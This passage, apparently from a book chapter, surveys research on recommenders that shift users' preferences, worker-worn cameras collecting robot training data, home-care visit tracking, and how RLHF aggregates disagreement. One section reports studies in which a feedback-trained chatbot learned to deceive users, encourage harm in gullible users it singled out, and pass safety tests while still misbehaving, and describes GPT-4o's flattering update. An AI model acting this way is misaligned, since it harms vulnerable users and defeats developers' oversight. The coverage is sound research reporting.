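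Ordinary training corrected each guess using only the error in the current round, so the program learned to guess without making later rounds easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With enough copies, the programs often learned to make later rounds easier, although nobody had changed their goal. Copies that happened to do this had lower errors, so the training kept them.

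The researchers next simulated a news service. Each article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted sooner. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, so a test on a weak system might miss the problem.

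As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each copy to a different environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This prevented most of the cheating in the guessing test but did not work well in the news simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement with one trained to maximise it over a longer period. The simulated users behaved less randomly when they held certain preferences. The long-term recommender shifted users' preferences away from their original ones and concentrated them in one small region. The short-term recommender did the same, but less strongly.

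To judge the recommendations fairly, the researchers scored them against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they had started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained another long-term recommender to do well on all three.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
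|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender satisfied users' preferences after changing them, but would have given them nothing of value by their original preferences. The remedy worked well in the simulation, even when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past clicks. But it reduced the score measured by users' current preferences by 30 percent, which a company that sells advertising might not accept. It also penalises welcome changes, such as a listener discovering that she loves jazz.

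Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and noted that nobody had yet measured how often such unwanted shifts happen in practice.

### Evidence from real systems

Platforms can influence what people click. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which a browser extension randomly rearranged search results to measure how much position affected clicks. But someone may click the first result because of its position without any change in what she wants.

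Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using a site they built to resemble YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. Making some people's recommendations politically one-sided had little effect on their views about policy. This is evidence against the idea that one-sided recommendations quickly radicalise most viewers, but the exposure was brief, whereas Russell's argument concerns software that can influence people for years.

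In a seven-week experiment on the social network X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that people who moved from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several issues. People who moved in the other direction showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may help explain why researchers who turned off the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarisation, since the people in that experiment had already used the algorithm for years.

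The experiment on X shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that the algorithm gained by making people easier to predict. The algorithm may have favoured posts that got more replies. To test Russell's claim, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on immediate clicks or one trained on clicks over several months. It could later show both groups the same random selection of posts and measure which group's clicks were easier to predict.

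Some predictions have little effect on anyone. Schools in Wisconsin use software that warns them which pupils may drop out. If the warnings worked, teachers would help those pupils and more of them would graduate, making the predictions less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in 2023 and could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

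A chatbot can also raise its score by influencing the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It learned to respond to a failed ticket booking by claiming that the booking had gone through, or by suggesting that the user might not want to travel after all.

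In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who would reward it for agreeing. When the researchers made only 2 percent of these users gullible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had planted clues to each user's personality in the background information, which made gullible users easier to identify than they might be in practice. Still, such selective behaviour is hard to detect, because an evaluator who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no gullible user.

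Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, so it could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Most of these simulated users had weaknesses from the start, and the chatbot learned to exploit them. But in one setting, the chatbot changed what users did. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic, since people don't reliably enjoy their first cigarette.

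OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of release because the updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubtful plans. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

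In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers higher and trusted that chatbot more. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward answers that make people more stubborn.

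### Which preferences should count

Such results make satisfaction an unreliable test of alignment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him has the higher total from the third step onward, and the total reaches 800 after ten steps. Bob is satisfied by then, so he would count as a success in a user survey.

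Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve, using invented examples and no data from real users. None worked in every case. A system that serves people's original preferences would protect Bob, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him that way even if he later wanted to change. A system that serves their final preferences can justify almost any influence, as long as people end up approving of it.

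A short-sighted system cannot plan a long campaign to change someone, so it seems safer. But a short-sighted learner can become far-sighted when engineers select among many copies of it, as the guessing test showed. Short-sightedness can also cause harm. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but makes readers trust the service less over time, and only a system that looks ahead will account for the lost trust. YouTube experimented with systems that look further ahead partly for this reason.

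The most cautious of the eight rules allows a system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. This protects Bob completely, but it means the system may not act at all in his case. Applied strictly, the rule could also stop a tutor from teaching a bored pupil to enjoy mathematics, if the pupil would rather be left alone.

Consent helps with some of these cases. A pupil who asks for lessons has agreed to let them change her, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his politics. But consent does not settle what to do when people change their minds. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

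People will disagree about whether the assistant should place the order, but it is easier to agree that it should not have spent the previous month soothing her worries about her health because doing so raised her ratings. An assistant trained only on her future satisfaction has an incentive to do this. Her developers would need to know why she changed her mind, and they couldn't learn that from her request or her ratings.

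## Cameras and tracking devices worn at work

Chatbots learn from people's writing and ratings. Robots need examples of physical work, which until recently hardly anyone had recorded on a large scale. Companies now collect them by having people wear cameras while they sew, cook or pack boxes. Thousands of Indian factory workers have worn these cameras, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). Someone who depends on a wage may find it much harder to refuse an employer's camera than to stop rating a chatbot when she dislikes what it learns from her ratings.

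### Head cameras in two garment factories

In late March and early April 2026, workers at two unconnected clothing companies near Delhi, Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel, had to wear head cameras for about two weeks. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 of them. The cameras came from Egolab, a start-up that two teenagers had founded in January to sell first-person footage to companies building robots. Build AI, an American company in the same business, bought Egolab in March.

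The workers heard other explanations, and some managers knew no more than they did. Personnel staff at Pearl Apparel said that clients would see the quality of the sewing and place more orders. A supervisor at Pearl Global said the footage was for "training", but did not say whom it would train. Ankush Yadav, a tailor at Pearl Apparel, and his friends prised open the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and conversations.

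According to its documents, Egolab blurs faces and mutes voices in the footage it passes on. In its pitch to factories, it also promised that workers opt in and can withdraw at any time. But workers at Pearl Global said nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing, according to Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*. Egolab's head of business operations told Scroll that the company had obtained consent "in our own way", and did not elaborate.

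In return for access, Egolab offered factories free reports on how their workers spent the day. A sample report attributed 51 percent of idle time to socialising and noted that people had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. Agre would have recognised this as a further use of captured records. The tailors around camera 02 may have been gossiping, or one may have been showing the others how to fix a difficult seam, and a manager who sees only the idle minutes can't tell which.

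Workers got a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras. One Pearl Global tailor earned 15,108 rupees a month, about £115, until strikes across the industrial area led to a rise to 18,500 in April. Others told Scroll they earned 20,000 to 30,000 a month for 12-hour shifts.

The tailor's footage was probably worth more than that. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai who earns 250 rupees an hour filming her own housework for the data company Objectways. The tailor's new wage comes to about 89 rupees an hour if he works eight hours a day for 26 days a month. At her rate, six hours of filming a day for 12 working days would have earned him 18,000 rupees, nearly a month's pay. His footage might have sold for less, because she records tasks that clients have asked for.

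The workers couldn't openly refuse. One woman took her camera off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. So they resisted quietly, leaving the cameras off after a trip to the toilet or removing them often enough to spoil the recording. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that not one worker wore the camera for a full eight hours, and both factories dropped the trial. The resistance worked because many people took part at once. It also required them to guess what the cameras were for. Another tailor said he would have preferred not to wear one if he had known it was training a robot.

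### People paid to record themselves

Market vendors in Bengaluru received a more honest explanation. The company collecting their footage told them it was for training robots, and several said they also heard that the robots might eventually do their jobs, according to Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026). They were paid but had no written contracts, and workers said the payment terms changed within days, as Kava reports in *In a Bengaluru market, vendors hired to train AI systems*.

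China has organised the work on a larger scale. By the end of June 2026 it had opened more than 70 robot training centres, where people in motion-capture suits fold laundry and smooth bedsheets, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). The online retailer JD.com is working with the city of Suqian to collect 10 million hours of data in two years, and plans eventually to involve 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 other people. Rest of World interviewed Gao Bo, a woman in her fifties who films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. She can do this while looking after her teenage son, and nobody had paid her for housework before. A full-time data collector in a smaller city told Yicai Global, in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, that he usually earned 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month and considered it a good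 job.

Other companies recruit through apps. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, pays people around the world to complete recording tasks with a small camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. The company told Shao that its network had recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026).

Gao can stop filming without losing another job, so her consent means much more than the tailors'. Consent is less clear when people are recorded in a workplace someone else owns. Two data suppliers in southern China told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of factories to put head cameras and wrist sensors on workers. One pays for the data and tells factory owners that trained robots will one day work in their factories. Owners can weigh the payment against the disruption, but the workers who wear the devices risk helping to replace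 themselves.

Even willing contributors may get only a small share of what their footage is worth. Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage. That is $15 to $50 an hour, if the low spending figure goes with the low number of hours and the high with the high. Sriramyachandra gets a little over $2 an hour. The difference has to cover equipment, checking and labelling as well as profit. The estimate may also be too high, since it was made during an investment boom.

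### From video to robot

Sriramyachandra's app blares "hands not detected" when she films badly, because the training depends on software being able to follow her hands. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, explain the process. Their team, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and two universities, used 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software first estimated how the camera was moving and located 21 points on each visible hand. The researchers then calculated how the wrist had moved since the start of each short stretch of video:

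ΔWᵗ = (W⁰)⁻¹Wᵗ

Here W⁰ is the wrist's position and orientation at the start, and Wᵗ is the same at time t. Both are measured relative to the room, so a cook who turns her head does not appear to have moved her hand. The researchers then converted the 21 points into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand. The model received the image and a written instruction, and learned to predict the movements that followed.

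A robot's body differs from a person's, so the researchers added about 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. They then trained the model on demonstrations of each task by a human-controlled robot. After one demonstration, the model could fold shirts successfully up to 88 percent of the time.

*Motus2* (2026) measured how much first-person human video helps a robot learn. The researchers gave a robot 20 attempts at each of five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb. The comparison model without the video failed every time. The average success rate was 51 percent with the video and 84 percent after further training on robot data. The final model always attached an eraser correctly but put a phone in place only 60 percent of the time. The robot was trained specifically for these laboratory tasks, so the results don't show that it could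 handle a new task in a busy factory. The roboticist Alan Fern told Rest of World that the approach was "very unproven" as a route to robots that work anywhere.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the model's error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. This helps explain why one worker has so little bargaining power. If a company has 20,000 hours, a tailor who adds 72 contributes log₂(20,072 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.005 of a doubling, so the company would hardly notice if he refused. A thousand tailors contributing 72 hours each would add 72,000 hours, or about 2.2 doublings.

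The calculation overstates what a thousand tailors in one factory could offer, because robots learn more from variety than from repetition. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) review research in which extra demonstrations in the same place soon added little, while new places and objects kept helping. They therefore collected video from 12,227 people, about half of whom recorded 21 minutes or less. A buyer that needs variety may find workers with rare skills harder to replace, but it can also buy a few minutes of video from each of thousands of people who never meet.

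### Whether the camera captures the skill

Scott described metis, or practical knowledge, as hard to put into written rules. A robot that learns from video does not need those rules because it learns from examples, as an apprentice does by watching. Video may therefore capture some practical knowledge that a manual would miss, which weakens the argument that such knowledge is safe from automation because nobody can write it down.

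An apprentice also handles the cloth, while a head camera shows where a tailor's fingers go but not how hard they press or how the fabric feels. Rick Zhuang, who manages AI products at Nvidia, told Shao that recognising an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool, especially when something hides part of the object. Developers now ask for wrist cameras partly for this reason.

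Editing the footage removes more, because Amirian and colleagues keep only the segments in which a person's hands perform the named task, and cut long stretches in which no hands are visible. This makes sense for teaching a robot to move, but part of a master tailor's skill is knowing when to stop and reconsider. At Pearl Apparel, the master tailor makes the sample garment that others copy. If he steps back for a minute to work out why a sleeve hangs badly, the software may discard that minute as time off the task.

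A factory could still replace many people with robots that lack this skill. If robots do the straight seams and the factory keeps one master tailor for the samples, young tailors will have fewer chances to become masters. The loss of knowledge would be hard to notice at first, as it was with the newer nurses who learned only from the form.

### Tracking home-care visits

The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, requires home-care workers to electronically log personal care and home health visits paid for by Medicaid. This system is called electronic visit verification. The log must include the type of service, who receives it, who provides it, the date, the place, and the times the visit starts and ends. Workers usually check in with a phone app, a call from the client's landline or a small device in the home. States that don't comply lose some of their federal funding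 for these services.

There are good reasons to check that visits happen. Care takes place in private, so an agency can bill for a visit that never happened, and a person who can't get out of bed may be left without food. The US health department's inspector general had warned about fraud in personal care for years. In several years, state Medicaid fraud units obtained more fraud convictions against personal-care attendants and agencies than against any other type of provider. If a worker doesn't check in, a live system can also alert the agency in time to send someone else. That benefit would justify some inconvenience even if the system saved no money.

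The Congressional Budget Office expected the requirement to save the federal government only about $290 million over ten years, while Medicaid spends more than $100 billion a year on care at home and in the community. As in Jharkhand, the accounts alone can't show how much of any saving comes from stopping fraud, because the app may also fail to record real visits.

Alexandra Mateescu interviewed workers and clients for *Electronic Visit Verification: The Weight of Surveillance and the Fracturing of Care*, a 2021 report from the research institute Data & Society. The report describes systems poorly suited to disabled people who direct their own care, whose aides may go with them to work, to the shops or to see friends. Some apps compare the phone's location with the client's home address and flag a check-in elsewhere as an exception, which somebody then has to explain. Workers described delayed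 wages and unpaid time spent correcting records. Some clients felt they had to stay near home to avoid causing their aides problems with the app.

Interviews can't show how common this was, but they reveal a harm that an audit of false claims would miss, because a client who gives up an outing has an accurate record of a visit at home. States and software companies chose to treat distance from the house as suspicious, though the law did not require this. The law requires a record of where care happens, which could be a library, but not satellite tracking. Under the law, the system should also not interfere with how care is delivered.

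Flags also fall mostly on honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 visits are false, and the software flags 15 of them along with 5 percent of the 980 real visits. Then 49 of the 64 flags are on real visits. If the agency withholds pay until someone explains each flag, about three-quarters of the delays will affect workers who did their jobs. It could instead pay everyone on time, investigate the flags afterwards, and recover the money for any claim that turns out to be false.

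### Devices that protect the wearer

The best argument for wearing a device at work is that it can protect the wearer from injury or illness. Coal miners breathe dust that can cause black lung, an incurable disease. Mines used to send dust samples to a laboratory, so the results came back long after the shift. Since 2016, US rules have required miners in the dustiest underground jobs to wear a monitor that measures dust during the shift. The miner can see the reading and move, and the operator can improve the ventilation before anyone exceeds the limit. Black lung takes years to develop, so it will take years to learn how much illness the monitors prevent. But there is no doubt that the dust causes the disease, and faster readings let miners and operators reduce exposure sooner.

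Cameras can make driving safer too. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech studied two trucking companies that recorded risky moments such as hard braking and had managers discuss the videos with drivers. These moments fell by 37 percent at one company and 52 percent at the other. The study had no comparison group, but a later one by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health did. It found that warning lights in the cab reduced risky driving when combined with coaching but made no clear difference alone. Both studies measured risky driving, not injuries, but they are a good reason to record drivers if someone uses the videos to help them improve.

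The evidence is weaker for sensors that vibrate when a warehouse worker bends too far. In small trials, people bent less while the sensor gave feedback. Researchers have much less independent evidence on whether this prevents back injuries over several years. A worker who has to lift 300 heavy boxes an hour may need a slower pace or a lifting machine more than a reminder to bend her knees.

The miner's monitor measures the air, shows him the result and obliges the employer to reduce the dust. Requiring him to wear it is therefore easier to defend than Egolab's cameras, even though he may have no more right to refuse. It would be harder to defend if managers used the monitor to time his breaks.

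### What the law allows

European data protection authorities consider consent from employees unreliable in most cases, because someone who fears for her job can't refuse freely. An employer therefore usually needs another legal basis for recording staff, and also has to limit what it collects. These rules would be a serious obstacle to a factory trading footage of its workers for free productivity reports.

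The EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use software to judge from its employees' voices whether they are bored or angry. A system that detects when a truck driver is falling asleep is allowed, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The ban doesn't cover most workplace monitoring. Software that counts a tailor's idle minutes, for example, is allowed under this rule because it doesn't infer her emotions.

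People who work through apps should have further protection under the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while they are not working. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers also gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions about their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

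Most EU countries have yet to put these rights into effect. National governments had until December 2, 2026, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws by December 1 (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) also lists Lithuania. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Until their own country adopts the required laws, they generally can't rely on the directive in a dispute with a private company.

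India's protections are weaker. Most of the privacy provisions in its 2023 data protection law, including those on consent, will not take effect until mid-2027. Even then, the law will let employers process personal data without consent for employment purposes, as Pasi (2026) points out in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap*. Pasi argues that this exemption might cover monitoring workers but would not cover selling their footage to AI companies. The law gives no clear test for when footage stops being personal, so a company could remove identifying details from a worker's footage and claim that she has no rights over what remains.

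The promise that workers can withdraw at any time is also hard to keep once their footage is public. In December 2025, before it bought Egolab, Build AI put 100,000 hours of first-person footage online for anyone to download. A worker who appears in such a collection can't recall every copy, and it is even harder to remove her clips' influence from a model already trained on them.

Astha Kapoor, who studies technology and society at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, told Scroll that workers need collective rights over such data. A robot trained on some tailors' footage could also replace tailors who never wore a camera. A union could negotiate over what the footage may be used for, how much workers earn from later sales, and whether a factory that installs the robots must retrain its staff. It could also refuse on behalf of everyone, and the buyer would then lose far more footage than the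 72 hours it would lose if one tailor refused.

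## Whether language models remove the need for standard inputs

A robot that learns from video can pick up part of a tailor's skill without an analyst first dividing the work into steps. Language models can similarly handle speech and writing that no one has first put into a standard format. If someone gives her date of birth as 03/04/1985, a chatbot can ask which month she means, and a refugee who doesn't know her date of birth can say so. The fourth view of machine-readability is that people no longer need to fit themselves into forms, because machines can now adapt to people.

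This would undo several of the losses that critics blame on fixed categories. In minutes, a model could summarise thousands of comments like the ones Nguyen enters beside his grades. The nurse could dictate that her patient has grown quieter and has little food in his kitchen, and software could alert his doctor the same day. People whom forms serve worst, such as applicants with irregular work or unusual households, have the most to gain.

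*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", an account of what people do that includes the context giving it meaning. A thin description records only the behaviour, often as a number. For example, Trobriand Islanders used to cross dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of these exchanges would make little sense to anyone who didn't know that the objects brought achievement and social standing.

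Kommers and colleagues draw on Scott's idea of legibility. They think thick description used to be impossible on a large scale because only people could write and interpret it, and that language models partly remove this limit. A hospital that judges itself by readmission rates could also use thousands of patients' own accounts to learn how illness had affected their work and families.

Kommers and colleagues' most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, a method social scientists use to turn text into data. A researcher might define how enraged people use punctuation, then have assistants score social media posts for it from 0 to 3. An expert usually has to write a new coding scheme for each study. Kommers and colleagues want models to write the schemes as well as apply them, while human coders check a sample.

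However, a score from 0 to 3 again contains little detail. An institution that deals with thousands of people has to compare them at some point. A benefits office can let a woman describe her household in her own words, but it must still decide whether to pay her. The model saves her the work of fitting her circumstances into the office's categories, but she now depends on it to do this accurately.

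### Talking to a chatbot before seeing a doctor

Clinics have begun to test this kind of translation. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a chatbot could start by asking patients what is troubling them, instead of having them choose a symptom category. Conversation can bring out things that a booking record misses. In a Boston study, two of the 114 patients who started a chat with Google's medical chatbot AMIE wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart.

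*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go straight to a specialist without a referral letter. The chatbot, PreA, asked about symptoms by voice or text and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Patients who used it also rated communication with the doctor higher (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44).

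Some of the work moved from the doctor to the patient. PreA saved the doctor about 1.1 minutes per patient after counting the time spent reading reports, while the patient spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. That is a small burden for a patient who would otherwise have spent the time in a waiting room.

The reports' account of the patient's history agreed with the doctor's notes in 65.8 percent of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the reports and notes disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7 percent of cases, and in the rest the doctor had written nothing to compare. So where notes on the history existed, the reports agreed with them at least 92 percent of the time (65.8 ÷ (65.8 + 5.7)). The doctors had seen the report before they met the patient, which may have influenced their notes, but the researchers found no systematic difference between these notes and those of doctors who had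 not seen a report. The comparison also could not reveal anything that both PreA and the doctor failed to ask about.

The trial also excluded people with psychological disorders and anyone who couldn't communicate by mobile phone, so it provides little evidence about some of the patients who most need a fallback.

The software can also make mistakes when it summarises the conversation afterwards. Sorin and Klang cite a study in which GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department notes left out clinically relevant information in 47 percent of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may omit much less. A summary can also distort what a patient meant. If she says "I think this is anxiety" and her record lists symptoms caused by anxiety, her guess has been recorded as a finding, and the next doctor may stop looking for another cause.

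### Sorting letters to a government agency

Russian law divides citizens' letters to public bodies into complaints, applications and proposals. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *AI Appeals Processor*, used 1,500 real letters to test software that sorts them into these types. Individual staff had chosen the right type 67 percent of the time, as judged by a panel of experts. The best model, an early language model called BERT, scored 82 percent. The agency deployed a simpler model that scored 78 percent and was cheaper to retrain, and staff checked every label. The average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25. Beskorovainyi led the development of the software, which is a commercial product. The tests did not include the larger models behind today's chatbots.

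A larger model would not fix the most common mistake, confusing complaints with applications, which accounted for 158 of the deployed model's 330 errors. The two categories overlap in law, and a tenant who reports a broken lift and asks for its repair may have written both. In a sample of 100 errors, 42 letters had two purposes like this. The tenant wrote freely and clearly, but the agency's records could hold only one label, so the agency would have to change its categories to record both purposes.

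Models can also leave a good deal of checking to people. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes AI checks of about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. On average, 76 percent of the checks needed no human intervention, which leaves a person about eight of the roughly 35 fields in each application.

### What a choice between two answers records

Language models themselves learn what people want partly from a narrow kind of input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

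The usual method assumes that the scores are related to people's choices by the Bradley–Terry formula, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give as:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the formula fits when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model preserves the disagreement, because the 60–40 split can be calculated from the gap. But a system that only maximises reward will always give answer A, and would do so even if the split were 51–49 and the gap only 0.04.

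For some questions, a chatbot should always give the majority's answer. If 60 percent of people pick the correct dose of a medicine, the chatbot shouldn't recommend the wrong dose 40 percent of the time. But when people disagree about how bluntly to comment on a friend's poem, the minority has made no mistake. People's comparisons of answers look the same in both cases, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training treats disagreement as noise around one right answer.

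Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^βr, where a higher β gives the reward more weight. If the earlier model gave A and B equally often, β = 1 produces the 60–40 split, β = 5 produces 88–12, and β = 10 produces 98–2. If the earlier model gave A only 20 percent of the time, β = 1 raises that to just 27 percent. The result therefore depends on the developer's choice of β and the earlier model's probabilities as well as on what people prefer.

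Halpern and colleagues also show that this training acts as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, it follows the eighteenth-century Borda rule, ranking each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer adds C, a slightly clumsier wording of B. Everyone prefers B to C. The 60 percent also prefer A to C, while the other 40 percent prefer both B and C to A. If each pair comes up equally often, people choose A 60 percent of the time against either rival. They choose B 40 percent of the time against A and 100 percent of the time against C, for an average of 70 percent. B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the developer had first reduced each pair to a majority verdict, as many do, A would still win. The people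 who compared the answers would not know that this choice had affected the outcome.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

Xiao and colleagues propose rewarding the model for variety as well as quality, so that its answers match the split in people's preferences. In the two-answer example, the model would give A 60 percent of the time. When they trained two small models this way, the mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell by 29 percent in one and 41 percent in the other.

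This makes a model more useful to a business such as a restaurant chain that wants to estimate how many customers would choose a vegan dish, but it doesn't necessarily help the person asking. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B. If the model picks answers at random in the same proportions, the chance that a user gets the answer she prefers is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. If the model always gave A, 60 percent of users would get the answer they prefer. To do better for everyone, the model has to find out which answer each user wants, perhaps by asking.

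Another approach is to predict the distribution of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. If half the raters give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had given it a 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that learns this distribution. Its predictions had several peaks more often when human raters disagreed more.

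Some disagreement is lost when the data is collected, before any model is trained on it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying different types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, because choices between two are not enough. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second group all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, even though nobody in the first group puts B first and a third of the second group does. If each person compares only one pair, the developer can't tell the groups apart.

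*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping information about individual raters so that researchers can see whether the same people disagree in the same way across many questions. This would help a model represent minorities, but it also requires a more detailed record of each rater's values.

### The reasons behind a preference

A complete record of people's preferences would still leave out their reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and that a system can't predict what they would want in a new situation without understanding those reasons. For example, two people may both prefer a short answer to a long one, one because she is in a hurry and the other because she found the long one condescending. If the long answer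 were respectful, only the first would still prefer the short one.

People's values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale. Tan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus, such as a free flight, would decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't here. A single reward score can't represent her position, because it must rate one option higher or rate both the same.

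Tan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate its standards. This would give a system less reason to shift people's preferences. But someone would have to decide who negotiates and what happens when the negotiators disagree. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets standards for an assistant, but OpenAI has the final say over it.

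Language models could help here because they have learned from human writing how people use words like "helpful" and "honest", including much that a choice between two answers leaves out. Tan and colleagues suggest combining this knowledge with more structured models of how people reason. A machine may learn more about human values from ordinary language than from a standard input, which is a good argument for the fourth view.

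### Records that nobody had time to read

If models can find meaning in ordinary language, they can also find it in old records. *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026) used language models to classify the organisations and leisure activities in an archive of interviews with Finns displaced from Karelia. The models reached about 94 percent of human performance, good enough for historians to consider using them to classify tens of thousands of entries. But their errors followed consistent patterns, so adding more interviews would not cancel them out.

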